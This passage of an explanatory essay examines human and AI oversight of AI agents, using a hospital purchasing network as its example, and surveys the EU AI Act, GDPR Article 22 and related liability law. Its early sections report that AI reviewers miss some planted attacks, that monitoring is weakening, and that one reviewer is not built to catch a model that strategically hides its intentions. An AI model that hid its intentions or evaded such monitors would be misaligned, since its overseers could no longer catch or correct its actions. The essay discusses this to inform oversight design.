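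### Relying on the vendor

A company that uses auto mode depends on Anthropic for both the agent and the check on it. Customers can't change the limits of three and twenty refusals, and Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers. If the server that reviews actions returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. That is a cautious default for code, but it could leave a hospital with a similar system unable to order anything.

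Vendors also choose which error rates to publish. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the AI reviewer in Cursor, another coding product. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions it misses, so customers can see that it is convenient but can't judge whether it is safe.

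Customers do have some independence. They can add their own rules, administrators can disable auto mode, and recent versions let users choose a different reviewing model. OpenAI has published the code of its reviewer, so outsiders can inspect how it works.

Outside testing also helps, although vendors usually control the terms. Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode with invented attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two research groups found faults in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes, and OpenAI could redact their public summary.

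The hospital can avoid some of this dependence by running its own tests. An AI reviewer could probably check 1,000 planted errors in a day, far more than a person could. If it caught 830 of them, the hospital would know the reviewer's catch rate on that kind of error to within about 2.3 percentage points.

### Who checks the checker?

Once software approves a hospital's orders, staff mainly see the few it rejects. If they lose their sense of what a normal order looks like, they can't tell when the software is wrong.

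Clicking "yes" hundreds of times a day probably doesn't preserve that skill either. Audits and regular ordering by hand would give staff more useful practice, but audits become less informative as the reviewer improves. With auto mode's error rates, about one in 1,170 approved actions would be harmful. An auditor checking approved actions at random, at two minutes each, would need 39 hours on average to find a harmful one. Planting errors is faster, but inventing realistic ones takes people who know the purchasing work well.

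AI developers face the same problem with their own agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI of what developers have publicly disclosed. When a developer switches to a new model, the monitoring software keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. Developers may also drop rules that have never caught anything, even though a useful rule against a rare disaster might not have caught anything either. At Anthropic, people read only about thirty summaries a week from the system that monitors its internal coding agents.

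Monitoring may also be getting harder. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. It found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that OpenAI's reviewer isn't meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

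An AI reviewer's catch rate therefore applies only to the agents it was measured on. The hospital should repeat its planted-error test whenever a vendor replaces the model behind either the agent or the reviewer. Until the new results are in, it could send more of the large payments to the clerk.

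## What does the law require, and who is responsible for an approved mistake?

The more large payments the hospital sends to the clerk for approval, the more likely the clerk is to eventually approve a forged invoice. Suppose that at the end of a four-hour shift, after approving 200 routine requests, the clerk approves an invoice for 18,000 euros with a thief's account number on it. The hospital's log now links a named employee to that payment.

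Legislators have specified in some detail when an organisation must assign a person to oversee AI agents, but they have mostly left courts, employers and philosophers to decide how much blame that person deserves for approving a mistake.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to do five things, illustrated here with software that rates the hospital's delivery drivers and allocates their shifts:

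| What the overseer must be able to do | What this means for a dispatcher |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Knowing that the score ignores mountain roads |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that people tend to accept a low score without question |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that 0.88 reflects late deliveries, not complaints |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Giving a low-scoring driver the shift anyway |
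| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting the software without leaving shifts unfilled |

An overseer can have all of these abilities without using them. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. It also doesn't generally require approval gates, so a person on the loop could satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

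The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell workers before using the system on them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that there is a gap between the two articles, because providers have to design oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but Article 26 doesn't clearly oblige deployers to implement them. A regulator could answer that deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which should include the measures. Until a court or regulator settles this, a hospital could appoint a well-trained dispatcher and still dispute whether it had to give that dispatcher the recommended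 screen.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

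### Which agents count as high-risk

The hospital's purchasing network probably falls outside these rules even after those dates. A table of common uses in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. The list of high-risk uses reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The hospital could therefore lose 18,000 euros to the forged invoice without Article 14 applying.

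The drivers' software is different, because the same list includes systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. Coverage depends on how a system is used, so a single network can contain some agents that the list covers and others that it doesn't. If the planning agent starts choosing drivers by their scores, the hospital may take on legal duties that it didn't have when the agent only counted gloves.

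An AI system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a benefits application. The case handler remains responsible for the decision, but the system is still high-risk because its answers materially influence the outcome. A tool that only translates the application falls under an exception for narrow tasks.

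General-purpose agents are harder to classify, since the same product can buy gloves or rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer wouldn't be enough. If a vendor excluded these uses and the hospital used the agent to rate drivers anyway, the hospital would legally become the provider. It would then itself have to meet the design duties in Article 14, even though it may not be able to inspect the software.

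### How the rules fit agents that call other agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions cover them, but describes its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

Article 14 is easiest to apply when one system gives one result to one person. Nannini and colleagues point out that in a chain of agents, people might never see the intermediate results. An overseer can "correctly interpret" a payment and still know nothing about the invented stock figure that caused it. The right to reverse an output doesn't help much, since the overseer doesn't know which output to reverse.

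A technical standard is supposed to translate Article 14 into detailed requirements. Nannini and colleagues doubt that its drafters have the evidence they need, because nobody has a validated way to measure whether oversight remains adequate along a whole chain. They also ask whether Article 14 allows oversight mainly through audits and supervision, or whether legislators would have to amend it.

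Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that oversight should rely more on what people do before an agent starts. In their example, a researcher has an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but reviewing general patterns later could miss a breach of confidence. They propose that the researcher write down rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect what happened and revise the rules. They consider this arguably compatible with Article 14. It seems compatible as an addition, but Article 14 also requires that people can intervene while the system runs, so good rules and a monthly audit wouldn't be enough on their own.

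Records are another weak point. Nannini and colleagues observe that current tools can check whether software permits an action, but not who has authority over it or how that person exercised it. They argue that an organisation needs records of both to demonstrate compliance. In the hospital, a record of which clerk reviewed which account, and with what information, would therefore be better evidence than a policy stating that "a clerk reviews new accounts".

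### Decisions and scores about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. People generally still have safeguards under these exceptions, and where the exception is a contract or consent, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

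Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 through a token gesture, such as having an employee click "confirm". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what the staff knew or how they had reached their decisions.

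The hospital's drivers could rely on the same principle. If a dispatcher confirms every shift allocation in a few seconds, without seeing which deliveries were late or why, the software is probably making the decision alone. A driver who loses most of their income would have a strong argument that the effect is significant, but a driver who loses a single shift might not.

Sometimes one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. This was the issue in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

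The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. As Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains, producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

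Suppose a marketplace scores delivery drivers and several hospitals refuse anyone below 0.9. Under this reasoning, the marketplace may be making the decision, even though it never assigns a shift. The court didn't define "strongly" as a percentage. A hospital that rejects 98 of every 100 low-scoring drivers seems to depend on the score, but its staff might have examined each case and usually agreed with the score. Evidence of what they looked at would help show which happened.

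The ruling concerns scores given to people, not to AI agents. If the score of the supplier's agent falls from 0.95 to 0.4, neither the agent nor the company that owns it has rights under Article 22. The law could be less clear for a self-employed courier whose personal agent is scored on the courier's own deliveries, because that score may in effect describe the courier.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package that would revise parts of the regulation. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft circulated among member states had dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. The separate amendment that postponed the AI Act's dates didn't change Article 22.

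### The UK, California and Singapore

The UK has moved further from the original rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Companies may now let software alone make many significant decisions if they inform the people affected and allow them to give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that phrase covers. A hospital in Leeds could therefore let software allocate shifts without a dispatcher, but a driver who lost work would still be entitled to have a person intervene.

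California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more exactly, in rules that took effect in January 2026. A human reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse that output and any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the software counts as replacing human decision-making. Businesses that already use such software for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then give notice, explain decisions on request and in many cases let people opt out.

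The definition also gives companies an incentive to appoint reviewers in name only. A company whose reviewers meet all three conditions does not have to follow the rules on automated decisions, and appointing a reviewer on paper costs less than giving people an opt-out. How well the rules work therefore depends largely on whether the regulator asks for evidence that reviewers actually analyse the output.

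Singapore relies on voluntary guidance, IMDA's framework for agentic AI, though organisations remain legally accountable under other laws for what their agents do. The framework covers company agents in general, including those that make no decisions about individuals, so it fits the hospital's purchasing network better than the privacy rules do. It recommends that organisations require approval at significant checkpoints, assign responsibilities clearly (including between themselves and their vendors), and check that human oversight remains effective.

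In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk-management guidelines for financial firms. According to the opinion piece in The Business Times, MAS urges firms in the guidelines to apply controls in proportion to their exposure and to how they use AI. The piece also mentions a more detailed MAS framework for agents in finance, which covers how firms can authorise and record agents' actions and escalate them for human review. Breaching MAS guidelines doesn't in itself lead to a fine, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk.

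| Rule | What it covers | What it expects of the person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems | Competence, training, authority, and the ability to override and stop | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about people | More than a token gesture, with power to change the decision | In force |
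| UK data law | Significant decisions about people | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers may define further | In force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Significant decisions about consumers and workers | Interpreting the output, analysing it and having authority to change the decision | In force, with a compliance deadline of 1 January 2027 |
| IMDA's framework | Agents in any organisation | Approval at significant checkpoints | Voluntary |
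| MAS's runtime framework | Agents in finance | Review of escalated actions | Guidance |

The clerk's approval of the forged invoice would probably fall outside all the binding rules in the table, because the payment wasn't a decision about a person and the purchasing network isn't high-risk. California's definition is still a useful standard for judging the approval. The clerk knew how to read the request and had the authority to refuse it. But the hospital expected the clerk to check 200 requests in four hours, or one every 72 seconds, and a proper check takes two minutes, so the clerk couldn't have analysed every request.

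### Can an oversight rule protect a bad system?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on abilities that people mostly lack, according to the research, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies also gave agencies a reason to adopt algorithms that would otherwise have seemed unacceptable, since an official could answer any criticism by pointing to the person who made the final decision.

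In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that made it kept the method secret. One of the court's reasons was that judges could disregard the score. But a judge who can't see how a score was calculated has little basis for deciding when to disregard it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review that justification and a democratic process had approved it. He calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight.

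The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, agrees with part of this diagnosis. Its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* examines common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems and finds many of them too optimistic. But its conclusion is less radical than Green's, and it recommends practical measures that developers and users can take to make oversight work.

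One reply to Green is that a person can do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as respecting the dignity of the person affected, giving reasons, or slowing a process down. A patient who has been refused a drug may want to talk to someone even if that person is no better than the software at judging the case. Crootof and her co-authors agree with Green that adding a person without defining their role often fails. They want lawmakers to specify the role and give people what they need to perform it.

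Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, took a different approach in an earlier paper on "institutionalised distrust". He accepted that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, which means that appointing one is not enough. He proposed treating them as democracies treat officials, by requiring them to justify their decisions, hold limited mandates and submit to review by others.

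Green's proposal has practical limits too. He wrote about governments, and a private hospital can't easily ask the public to approve its purchasing software. Approval before adoption also gives little assurance about a network in which vendors replace the models every few months. His demand for evidence is easier to apply to a hospital. If the hospital cites its clerk as a safeguard, it should be able to state what share of planted errors the clerk catches. If the clerk catches 14%, the hospital should stop calling the clerk's approval a safeguard and replace it with another control.

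This standard should also apply to the alternative. If a hospital rejects the agents because its reviewers catch too few errors, it goes back to people ordering by hand, who also make mistakes such as paying forged invoices.

### Who bears the loss

The thief owes the hospital 18,000 euros but is unlikely to pay. The bank may owe nothing, because the hospital authorised the transfer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't. A bank that skips this check may have to refund the money. But business customers can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, and a purchasing network might well submit them that way. A hospital that opted out to save time, or ignored the warning, would normally bear the loss.

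The hospital could try to recover the money from the clerk, but how much it could recover depends on the country. German labour courts, for example, usually excuse an employee's slight negligence, split the loss between employee and employer for ordinary negligence, and impose full liability mainly for gross negligence or intent. An employer that allowed 72 seconds for a two-minute check would struggle to prove gross negligence.

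The vendor's liability depends mostly on its contract with the hospital. In 2025, the EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability. Its revised rules on defective products, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, let individuals claim compensation for harm such as injury. A patient injured by a faulty agent might be able to claim under these rules, but a hospital that had only lost money could not.

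### The clerk as a crumple zone

Even if the clerk pays nothing, colleagues and managers may still hold the clerk responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. Her 2019 paper of that name examines the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors over the design of the systems they were using.

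In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators faulted the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to guard against complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

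As that case shows, a person can be at fault and still take more than their share of the blame. The clerk could have refused the payment, but didn't choose the number of requests, the shift length or what appeared on the screen. Accident investigators sometimes ask whether a similar person in the same position would have made the same mistake. Most of Anthropic's testers, for instance, approved the dangerous command. If the hospital's other clerks would also have missed the forged invoice, replacing this clerk won't prevent another theft.

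The answer would change if the screen had shown both account numbers in red, the clerk had been given ten minutes, and colleagues caught nine in ten such invoices. Elish warns about where blame tends to fall, but that doesn't settle how much of it is deserved. Tomašev and colleagues apply Elish's idea to delegation chains and want to avoid adding human experts "merely to absorb liability".

### Was anyone in control?

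The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in 2018. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, people have meaningful control over an automated system if it meets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

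The hospital pays an invoice because it owes the supplier money. Replacing the supplier's account number with the thief's did not change the network's decision to pay, so the network failed to track that reason, even though a person was in the loop. Planted errors come close to a practical test of tracking, because they change one fact that ought to matter and show whether the payment still goes through.

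Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished immediate reasons from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly while ignoring its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The payment agent likewise responded well to an immediate reason, the invoice being due that day, but missed the hospital's broader aim of paying only what it owes.

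The tracing condition is harder to judge. The clerk understood invoices but may not have known that the agents had never verified the account. The purchasing director understood the network but may not have known how few forgeries the clerks caught. If nobody had both kinds of knowledge, the network failed this condition too. The test would then show that meaningful control was missing, but it would not identify anyone to hold responsible.

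Baum and colleagues propose strict moral answerability to close this gap. The principal must answer for what the agent did, even if no one was at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions earlier. Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people affected, which is different from deserving punishment. In the hospital, that duty would fall on the director and the group's management before the clerk, and management would have to explain why 200 requests a shift seemed reasonable.

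They also sort failures into four kinds, which would help an investigator here because each kind points to a different person or team. The director may never have written a rule about new accounts (specification). The rule may have lost its meaning when somebody turned it into settings (translation). The agent may have broken the rule (compliance), or someone may have missed earlier warning signs in the logs (inspection).

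One objection is that two hospitals could run equally careless networks, but only the one that a thief happens to target would have to explain its precautions. Requiring both to report how many planted errors their clerks catch would make the other hospital answer for its precautions too.

### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues assign responsibility through contracts. In their market, each party answers to whoever gave it the task and can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. If the hospital hires a buying service, and that service hires a payment service that pays a thief, the hospital claims its 18,000 euros from the buying service. The buying service then tries to recover the money from the payment service. But in a long chain, the person at the top can't audit everyone below, and responsibility may become so diffuse that nobody accepts it.

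Tomašev and colleagues use the term "liability firebreaks" for fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability or ask the human principal to renew its authority. Software has no money of its own, so if an agent accepts liability, the company behind it has to pay, probably through insurance.

A firebreak of the first kind would achieve nothing between the hospital's own agents, because the hospital would be claiming against itself. It could work if an outside company ran the payment agent. Suppose one in 200 payments to new accounts is fraudulent and each fraud costs 18,000 euros. The average loss is 90 euros per payment, so the company would have to charge at least that much to accept the risk. If a ten-minute phone call costs the hospital 5 euros and catches nine in ten frauds, checking costs an average of 14 euros per payment, including losses from the frauds it misses.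 The hospital would do better to make the calls and insure only against the remaining losses.

The second option is riskier for the clerk. When the agent stops and asks for authority, the clerk's approval transfers responsibility back to the hospital and is recorded under the clerk's name. If that request is number 201 in the ordinary queue, the firebreak turns the clerk into a moral crumple zone, blamed for a mistake they had little chance to catch. A payment company would also have a reason to ask often, since each approval relieves it of a liability. The contract should therefore limit how many such requests the company can send, and route them to a finance manager who has time to phone the supplier. It should also provide that an approval shifts liability only if the request showed the change of account number.
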